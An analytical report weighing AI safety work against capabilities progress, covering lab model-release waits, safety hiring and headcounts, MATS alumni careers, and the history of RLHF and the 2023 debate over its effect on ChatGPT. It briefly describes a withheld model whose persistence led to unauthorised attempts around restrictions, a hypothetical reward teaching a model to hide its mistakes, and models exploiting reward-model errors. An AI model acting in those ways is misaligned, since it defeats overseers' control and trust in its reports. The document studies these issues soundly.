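The 14-day wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can exceed 14 days. But each wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the commitment hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if all capabilities research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

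The wording leaves safety researchers free to use the new model from the first day. For example, they could use it to check the records of older agents for signs of deception while capabilities researchers are still working with its predecessor. This gives safety researchers a two-week head start without reserving any chips for them. Managers would have to decide which projects qualify, and dual-use work would cause the same difficulty as it does under a compute cap.

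### The cost of finding a problem late

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on 28 September, illustrates how a safety problem can waste capabilities work. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent keep working after an error, but it may also lead the agent to look for ways around a restriction. OpenAI had already used the compute to train the model when it decided against releasing it.

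Testing earlier can save time in a training run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, and on day 30 a faulty reward begins to teach the model to hide its mistakes. The lab saves a copy of the model every day. If a daily test catches the fault on day 32, the lab goes back to the copy from day 30 and loses two days. If the lab tests only at the end, it loses 70 days. Suppose also that the daily tests use 1 percent of the run's compute, which adds one day in total whether or not there is a fault. Daily testing is then worthwhile, on speed alone, if the chance of such a fault is more than about 1.5 percent.

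That calculation makes three assumptions that favour testing. The first is that the test works, but real tests miss things. The second is that the lab has to go back, but a few days of extra training at the end might correct the behaviour, or at least appear to. The third is that somebody will refuse to release the model until the fault is gone. A lab that would release it anyway loses no time by finding the fault late, so the daily tests would only delay it by a day.

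## Staffing, hiring and career moves

When Anthropic moved staff from its model-building teams to alignment and security in 2026, each transfer took an identifiable person away from capabilities work. The effect of hiring from outside is harder to judge, because a new safety researcher takes resources from capabilities research only if that person would otherwise have worked on it, or if their salary would have paid for someone who did.

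A lab hiring both safety and capabilities researchers will probably run short of good candidates before it runs short of money for salaries. OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of up to $445,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. A thousand people on that salary would cost $445 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Base pay leaves out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary, but a lab with this much money can usually still afford both a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher.

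So a lot depends on where the new safety researcher would otherwise have worked.

| Without the safety job, the person would have worked | Capabilities researchers lost | Safety researchers gained overall |
|---|---|---|
| On capabilities at the same lab | At most one, at this lab | One |
| On capabilities at a rival lab | At most one, at the rival | One |
| On safety at a non-profit or in government | None | None |
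| Outside AI | None | One |

A capabilities team that loses a researcher can hire somebody else, so the loss is "at most one" researcher. If the replacement comes from outside AI and is 80 percent as productive, capabilities research loses a fifth of one researcher's output.

### What the labs advertise for

In March 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reported that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, so OpenAI was advertising four of them for every research job, whether in safety or capabilities. OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists a daily archive of both companies'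 job postings.

Denain and Hutcheson don't divide the research jobs into safety and capabilities. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, which also covers Google DeepMind, comes closer to doing so. It found the most safety openings at Anthropic, while OpenAI had only seven research postings and none for its alignment team. OpenAI's research teams might have been full or hiring privately, or the company might have decided to concentrate on products. The comparison is also less clear because the category that contains AI safety includes security engineering but not alignment and interpretability jobs, which count as research.

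In another tally, Anthropic's careers page listed roughly 430 openings, including 18 in safety and alignment and 48 in trust and safety, which mostly deals with product misuse. Safety's share was therefore about 4 percent, or about 15 percent if the trust and safety jobs are included.

Job postings are also a poor guide to how many people a lab hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI during 2025 and more at Google DeepMind. But 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks can help reduce the largest risks, so a change in its opinion of a team would look the same as a change in hiring.

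Job postings indicate which skills the labs want. OpenAI advertised for a researcher to train and evaluate models so that they take fewer harmful or misaligned actions. Applicants "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", but they must understand research on frontier models. The researcher would work closely with the capabilities, pretraining and post-training teams (post-training is the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves). Someone qualified for this job could probably get one on those teams too.

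AI safety training programmes select for skills similar to those a lab would want in people hired to improve its training runs. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, takes about 120 fellows at a time and pairs them with about 100 mentors. When it scored applicants for experimental research in its summer 2026 programme, research skills counted for 50 percent, technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. Specialists benefited mainly because MATS cut the research score by up to 40 percent for applicants whose experience was far from the projects they had chosen.

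Experienced people are the scarcest. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* examined 69 openings at safety organisations. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, but the median among those was four. Anthropic's careers page had nearly the same share of early-career jobs as those 69 openings. Doubling the number of new graduates in safety would therefore do little at first to relieve competition for people who have already run large experiments.

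Post-training jobs also fill faster than safety jobs. Among 500 jobs that opened and closed on a specialist job board, the median post-training job stayed up for 19 days, compared with 41 for alignment and interpretability and 52 for testing models' defences and building safeguards. Post-training teams may have more good candidates or hire people they already know, and safety teams may be choosier. A listing can also stay up for months because the company wants to hire several people from it, so a long wait doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of candidates.

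Comparing pay could help show whether safety and capabilities teams recruit from the same pool. If the same people can do either job and don't mind which, a lab that pays its safety staff much less will lose them to the capabilities team. A lasting gap would suggest that the skills differ or that people accept less money to work on safety. The published figures are too incomplete to compare the two. On the same job board, only about a third of the listings gave a salary, and the median range across all specialities was $210,000 to $325,000. The top of OpenAI's range for its biological and chemical risk researcher is 37 percent above that $325,000, so at least some safety jobs pay very well.

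### How many people work on safety

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to a count based mainly on safety organisations' websites. About 600 did technical work and 500 did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. A similar estimate for 2022 gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The technical field doubled in three years, which is fast for a research field but slow compared with the growth in the labs' compute.

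The count has errors in both directions. A researcher at one university centre said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. A member of another institute thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. The count also omitted several Chinese groups and academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

The largest uncertainty is how many safety staff the companies employ. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives figures from Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), which put safety staff at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had found only 15 people doing technical safety work. OpenAI can hardly have hired 185 safety researchers in half a year, so the two counts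 must use different definitions. Using Olson's figure for the companies would raise the worldwide total from about 1,100 to about 1,400.

The 3.4 percent figure also understates safety's share of research jobs, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If a fifth of the employees, or 2,200 people, did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 17 percent of the researchers.

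We can use the same invented numbers to estimate how much safety staffing could be slowing capabilities research. If all 373 safety staff moved to capabilities, they would join 1,827 others and increase the research labour there by about 20 percent. By the Greenblatt formula used earlier, software progress would then be about 11 percent faster. But if only one in four of them would do capabilities research without safety jobs, the speedup would be just under 3 percent. The estimate depends as much on that fraction as on the headcount, and nobody has measured the fraction.

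### Counting publications instead

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to judge the balance between safety and capabilities work from what the labs publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to estimate from the titles whether each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

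Finke doubts that this measure reflects the labs' real priorities. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year over ten years, so reclassifying a single post can change a year's share by about 17 percentage points. The method also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* added that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis had missed. One reader objected that labs publish little of the work that improves their main language models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes its scientific research, which lowers its safety share.

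That last objection is serious because safety's share of a lab's publications can fall without anyone changing jobs. A lab might complete 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year and publish eight of each, so safety makes up half its publications. If it does the same work the next year but publishes 16 of the capabilities projects, perhaps to impress customers, safety's share falls to a third. Finke acknowledges that something like this might explain the decline at Anthropic.

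### Where the graduates of safety programmes go

Safety training raises the worry that capabilities teams could hire the skilled machine-learning researchers it produces. MATS is a good programme to check for this because it had trained 446 people by early 2026 and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, is the largest of its kind.

MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 78 percent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment or on ways to control AI systems, some of them independently. One respondent reported working on capabilities, and two more people reported this later or from outside the main sample. Of these three, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was at a startup programme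 intended to improve safety.

But fewer than half of those alumni answered the survey, and people who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply. If a fifth of those who didn't reply were working on capabilities, the true figure would be about 11 percent. MATS's later career records show a similar figure, with eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

Whether eight to one is a good result depends partly on how much each person contributes. The eight safety researchers outweigh the one capabilities researcher if the average capabilities researcher adds less than eight times as much danger as the average safety researcher removes. A writer from MATS guessed that adding one typical safety researcher might compensate for adding 100 capabilities researchers, but said ten was possible. People who doubt that current safety research does much good would say that one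 safety researcher makes up for less than one capabilities researcher.

The ratio also doesn't measure what the programme changed. Suppose eight of nine graduates go into safety and one goes into capabilities. MATS could have either reduced or increased the number of capabilities researchers, depending on what the nine would have done without it. If five would have worked on safety, two on capabilities and two outside AI, the programme reduced the number by one. If five would have worked on safety and four outside AI, it increased the number by one.

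Alumni's accounts give some support to the worry that safety training also prepares people for capabilities work. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 and asked how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills came top with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Most of these would also help someone apply to a capabilities team. Mentors and friends who work in safety might still steer graduates towards safety jobs.

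### People who moved, and people who did both

A few people can matter more than a programme's average graduate. Dario Amodei was overseeing safety research at OpenAI when he helped lead the development of its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He did so partly for safety reasons, because his teams wanted to train models on people's judgments and needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Amodei also argued that OpenAI should build the larger models quickly but delay their release to allow time to work on their dangers.

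Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 and on the related scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and compute, left with Amodei to found Anthropic in 2021.

Some critics believe that this group of safety researchers brought ChatGPT forward by several years. They note that Google, which had invented the underlying technique, didn't commit to training at such a scale until ChatGPT alarmed its executives. But Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, had already built the first GPT model, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted to scale it up. OpenAI might well have done so without the safety researchers, though perhaps later, and nobody can say with confidence how much later.

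This is hard to describe as a loss of people from safety to capabilities, because those involved thought that building larger models was part of making AI safe. A headcount could classify them as either. The episode is still the best evidence that people recruited or funded for safety can greatly advance capabilities. One such group could do more for safety or for capabilities than hundreds of ordinary graduates.

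Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of future, more general AI, and that about 16 remained by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought that people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, and that those focused on safety were losing influence. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but his estimate of 16 is close to the 2025 count's figure of 15 technical safety staff.

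Those 14 departures don't mean that capabilities work gained 14 people. Leike went to Anthropic and continued working on alignment, so the field kept a safety researcher whom OpenAI lost. Some who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could do similar work. The departures would have helped capabilities research at OpenAI only if the company had used the vacant positions for it, and Goldman's report doesn't establish that it did.

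Capabilities researchers leave over safety too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He left out of concern that AI could cause human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his announcement drew 159 million views. Anthropic's pretraining team lost a researcher without any safety team hiring one. If other capabilities researchers share Coxon's fears, a lab that does more to reduce the danger might keep more of them, and its safety work would then help it staff its capabilities work.

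### Who joins a lab because of its safety work

Supporters of safety hiring argue that it brings in people who would never have taken a capabilities job. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, partly leading research on the risks of powerful AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a new job helping to design Claude's character. Anthropic's capabilities teams lost nobody, since Carlsmith came from outside the company. But Open Philanthropy lost an experienced researcher, so safety work gained less than one additional person overall.

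Some evidence also suggests that people will work on safety for less money. MATS paid its fellows $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and 30 percent of the alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part without pay. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three unpaid months can be a good investment if they lead to a job that pays several hundred thousand dollars.

Anthropic's success in recruiting from other labs fits the idea of mission-driven hiring, but doesn't prove it. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to one. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent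 at OpenAI. Fortune attributes some of the enthusiasm to Anthropic being a fashionable and fairly new startup. Anthropic's shares may also have seemed a better investment. Google DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its employees without having Anthropic's reputation for safety.

If the reputation does help, it probably helps capabilities teams as well, so a safety team can benefit capabilities even if none of its members works on a training run. For every 1,000 people hired, the difference between 80 and 67 percent retention is 130 employees whom Anthropic doesn't have to replace. If its safety work explained a fifth of that difference, Anthropic would keep 26 more people, and many of them would be building models. Critics of safety careers at the labs have long complained that visible alignment research attracts idealistic engineers to companies whose main business is making AI more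 powerful.

The labs' safety teams may compete for staff more with other safety organisations than with capabilities teams. Labs offer high salaries, access to the best models and shares in the company. METR, a non-profit, advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" but has no shares to offer. Matching lab salaries is also expensive for donors. A gift of $10 million pays for 50 researchers for a year at $200,000 each, but only 22 at $445,000.

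Governments can recruit some specialists even though they usually have less freedom than companies to raise salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 50 people in technical safety work in the 2025 count, more than any company or other organisation on the list. Broader definitions would put some labs ahead of it, but its size suggests that pay isn't the only thing that matters to recruits. When people leave government bodies for a lab's safety team, capabilities research doesn't shrink, but fewer people outside the companies can check the companies' claims.

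### How to find out who would have done what

Job postings and headcounts can't show whether safety hiring reduces capabilities hiring. Two labs could each report adding 20 safety researchers and 200 capabilities researchers in a year, even if the 20 safety researchers at one lab had all turned down offers from its capabilities team and those at the other would otherwise have stayed at universities.

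Applicants who narrowly miss a safety job or fellowship would make a good comparison group for those who get one. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme. Mentors ranked the finalists, made offers to those at the top of their lists and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss one are probably quite similar. If each of the 100 or so mentors kept a separate list, a researcher could track up to 100 such pairs and compare how many people in each group were doing capabilities work two years later.

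If 20 percent of the applicants who missed out went into capabilities work and only 10 percent of the fellows did, the programme would seem to be drawing people away from it. The opposite result would support the critics. With 100 pairs, a difference of ten percentage points is about twice the standard error, so one year's applicants would barely be enough to detect it. Some of those who missed out would join other safety programmes, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

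Labs could learn more from their own recruitment records, especially those of candidates who had offers from both a safety team and a capabilities team, and of candidates who turned down a safety job. Safety hiring would be taking people from capabilities research if most of those who turned down a safety job went to capabilities teams at other companies, but not if most stayed in universities or at non-profits.

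Anthropic's transfers offer a test of whether capabilities teams can replace the people they lose. Epoch AI's archive could show whether the company advertised more pretraining and reinforcement learning jobs in the months after the transfers. If it didn't, the teams might still have hired privately or given the work to AI agents, so Anthropic would have to say who or what took it over.

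## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that improved products

Amodei's teams at OpenAI wanted larger language models partly so they could train them on people's judgments. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as safety research in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. RLHF is probably the best-known example of safety work that also advanced capabilities. Since 2023, safety researchers have argued about how much it sped up AI development.

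### Turning choices into rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write the rule that sets the system's reward. This is easy for a video game with a score, but very hard for cleaning a table or summarising an article. If the rule only roughly matches what the programmer wants, the system may learn to score well without doing it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the rule with people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a score:

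chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. If people choose B more often than predicted, training moves the two scores closer together. Meanwhile, the robot keeps practising, and the reward model scores its attempts so that people don't have to watch them all. People judged less than 1 percent of what the systems did, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

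RLHF was dual-use work from the start. The paper opens with a practical reason for it. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on problems with a well-specified reward, and removing that limit would make it useful for much more. The paper also gives a safety reason, the concern that an AI system's objectives might not match what people value.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, built a prototype with Alec Radford in mid-2017 that applied the method to language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Much of the early work was on summaries, which suit the method because people can easily pick the better of two summaries even if they can't write a rule for what makes one good. After a follow-up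 paper in 2020, some of the team began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and it often treated a request as text to continue. In one hand-picked example, the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

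About 40 contractors helped to build a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with good answers, and GPT-3 was first trained to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so this is much quicker than showing people one pair at a time. Finally, the imitation model was trained on another 31,000 prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

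A model that practises for long enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. To discourage this, the training subtracts a penalty when the model moves too far from the imitation model:

training score = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.3. A very large β would stop the model from learning much, while a β of zero would let it exploit the reward model's mistakes.

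Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They were judging how well the answers served requests like those of OpenAI's customers. The compute a model of this type needs to write a word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so the smaller model needs less than a hundredth as much. The smaller model didn't contain more knowledge than GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

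The improvement took very little compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute. If OpenAI had instead used that compute to pretrain GPT-3 for 1.8 percent longer, its customers would hardly have noticed the difference.

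Those figures leave out the contractors' pay and the failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues report that even with data collection and experimental runs, the cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. So even a capabilities manager who cared only about product quality would have been right to give this safety team the chips it used.

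The safety gains were more mixed. When answers should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as many without that request, and many more when asked to be toxic. During training, the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and the model usually followed even harmful instructions.

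The first version also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. The team removed most of this alignment tax by mixing some text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on into the reinforcement learning.

### ChatGPT and the argument of 2023

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. It released the model on 30 November as a free research preview. According to an account reproduced by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

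That month Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, was the leading critic in the discussion that followed.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka and other critics |
|---|---|---|
| How much did RLHF matter to the business? | Not much, since imitation works nearly as well | It explains most of ChatGPT's success |
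| Would others have used it soon? | Yes, once it was worth money | Perhaps not, since the only labs using it had close links to the original team |
| How much did ChatGPT speed up AI? | Probably by one to four weeks | By about 8 to 16 weeks, through the equivalent of some $10 billion of investment |
| Did alignment research need it? | Yes, because harder methods build on it | It may hide problems, and if others would have developed it anyway, safety gained little |

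Habryka's $10 billion estimate was for ChatGPT as a whole, and he later clarified that he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT raised OpenAI's value and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, so it should count as extra spending on capabilities research.

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they found out what it could do. He thought most useful safety work would happen when systems were closer to being dangerous, so a delay followed by faster progress could leave less time for that work. His argument assumes that investment would have caught up quickly after a delay, which nobody can check.

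### How far imitation would have gone

OpenAI already had an alternative to RLHF a year before InstructGPT became the default. In January 2021, it gave customers models trained only to imitate contractors' answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with an imitation-only model of the same size. They also tested models trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks with written instructions.

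| Alternative to the largest InstructGPT | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% |
| Imitation of contractors' answers | 73% |
| Training on FLAN | 78% |
| Training on T0 | 79% |

The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much imitation and reinforcement learning each contributed to the improvement. The 85 percent preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7, and the 73 percent preference for InstructGPT over the imitation model corresponds to a gap of about 1.0. By that measure, imitation accounted for about 40 percent of the improvement and reinforcement learning for the other 60 percent.

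This estimate is shaky because the results don't fit on a single scale. The 71 percent figure implies that GPT-3 with a good prompt is slightly better than the imitation model, but the contractors rated it worse. Still, a product that loses nearly three comparisons in four is noticeably worse, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well.

Christiano was thinking of a better kind of imitation, like that used for text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model that learned to imitate the model outputs human reviewers rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used a reward model and reinforcement learning, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which it was only modestly better. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Text-davinci-002 still depended on people's ratings, so it shows that a lab could get much of the benefit of human feedback without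 reinforcement learning, but not that a lab could do without the feedback.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, took a middle position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He thought that a single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, but that several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", though this would have been difficult. He described this procedure as a bit more like reinforcement learning.

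When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it explained that plain imitation has a weakness because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while contractors write answers based on their own knowledge. Suppose a contractor correctly names the capital of Burkina Faso, which the model has never learned. Imitating that answer teaches the model to name a city confidently when it has no idea. A reward model can instead score an admission of ignorance higher than a wrong guess, provided the people comparing the answers notice the mistake.

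Average preferences may also understate what RLHF is worth to a company. One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that RLHF is modestly better than imitation at producing good answers and has a larger advantage at avoiding bad ones. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each had one conversation and one in 100,000 went embarrassingly wrong, people would have 130 embarrassing conversations a day to post online. A tenfold reduction in such failures might hardly change the average rating, but it could determine whether a cautious company releases the product.

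Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its release in February 2023, showed what happens without RLHF. But this claim relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing. Another participant replied that Bing repeated itself in ways other models without RLHF did not, which suggested poor training in general. Bing is weak evidence for either side.

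### Who else was close

Learning from human preferences was already a common idea. Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from people's ratings or rankings, and they say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. Between 2016 and 2020, other researchers also used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing. Somebody would almost certainly have used human feedback to train a large language model eventually.

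It is harder to say when. Habryka argued that no unconnected capabilities lab had built the necessary system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.) Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind, a separate company, announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Sparrow is only a partial counterexample, because Irving, one of its senior authors, had started OpenAI's language-model team before moving to DeepMind.

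Google had also been working on chatbots, including Meena and LaMDA. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these models were good at chat, but that their published examples were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. He contrasted this with an assistant that could help him rewrite his code. Google could therefore have had a popular chatbot without finding the product people turned out to want.

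Christiano's best candidate was Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who moved his team to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought that this team would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. Schulman's team could also draw on several years of RLHF research inside OpenAI, so its success isn't independent evidence that another company would have succeeded as quickly.

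Once RLHF had proved useful, researchers soon found simpler versions. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several, including direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The quick arrival of simpler versions shows that many people could work on the problem once they knew it was worth solving, but not how long they would otherwise have taken to realise that it was.

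If others would have developed RLHF anyway, both the safety benefits and the harm of doing it early are smaller. One critic concluded that the work must then have been roughly neutral. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. He also thought the timing favoured safety, because researchers could learn from RLHF for several years before it had much commercial value.

That description is fair for 2017 to 2020, when there were almost no products to improve, but less so for 2022. If another lab would have caught up by early 2022, the safety researchers got their head start while barely speeding up capabilities. If other labs would have needed until 2024, the head start includes the launch of ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

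### The chat window and the timing

OpenAI's staff didn't think ChatGPT was a much stronger model. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) quotes Schulman as saying that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks were about the same as earlier models', but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year, and that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Liam Fedus credited the conversational training data with a large improvement.

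OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT. It was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it caused far less excitement. Schulman said that putting a chat window on such a model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although the model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. So RLHF alone wasn't enough to create a mass product. A free chat window on the original GPT-3 probably wouldn't have been enough either, since it would sometimes have answered a question with more questions.

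RLHF and the chat window were complements, so dividing credit for ChatGPT's success between them can mislead. Suppose ChatGPT would have had 100 million users with both, 10 million with only the chat window and 5 million with only RLHF. Removing RLHF would lose 90 percent of the users, and removing the chat window would lose 95 percent. Christiano objected that if every important influence on AI investment got as much credit as Habryka gave RLHF, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. The separate effects of complements can add up to more than 100 percent, but then it's wrong to credit the whole effect to RLHF alone.

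Timing also mattered. By late 2022 models had improved a lot since GPT-3, but few people outside the field had noticed. Christiano expected the public to find out anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4, which happened in March 2023. On that view, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most three and a half months.

This is a good argument that the release of ChatGPT mattered less than it seemed, but a weaker one about RLHF, because GPT-4 used it too. Without RLHF, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 would have existed in the form people knew. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, and Schulman recalled that early versions tuned with the company's existing instruction-following methods were sometimes amazing but also unreliable and occasionally unhinged.

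### Billions of dollars and weeks

Habryka based his estimate on guesses about investment. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, broadly defined to include internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that this total could vary by half from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of the variation explained by products.

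Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably accept the figure, which came to 2 to 5 percent of the total. He thought this much extra investment would bring powerful AI forward by only a week or two, and by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka estimated a longer speedup, mainly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards powerful general AI and thought ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

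The table combines the midpoints of their estimates for ChatGPT with two possible shares for RLHF. One half is the least that Habryka would accept, and one fifth is an invented figure for someone who thinks RLHF mattered less.

| Effect of ChatGPT's release | If RLHF explains a fifth | If RLHF explains half |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks (Christiano) | 0.5 weeks | 1.25 weeks |
| 12 weeks (Habryka) | 2.4 weeks | 6 weeks |

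The answer varies by a factor of almost five depending on the effect attributed to ChatGPT, and by a factor of two and a half depending on RLHF's share of that effect. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how a popular product affects AI development, and more experiments comparing RLHF with imitation wouldn't settle it. If the answer is half a week, almost any real benefit to safety would justify the work. Six weeks is a serious downside, though still small compared with the year of delay that some of the 2026 compute proposals are meant to achieve.

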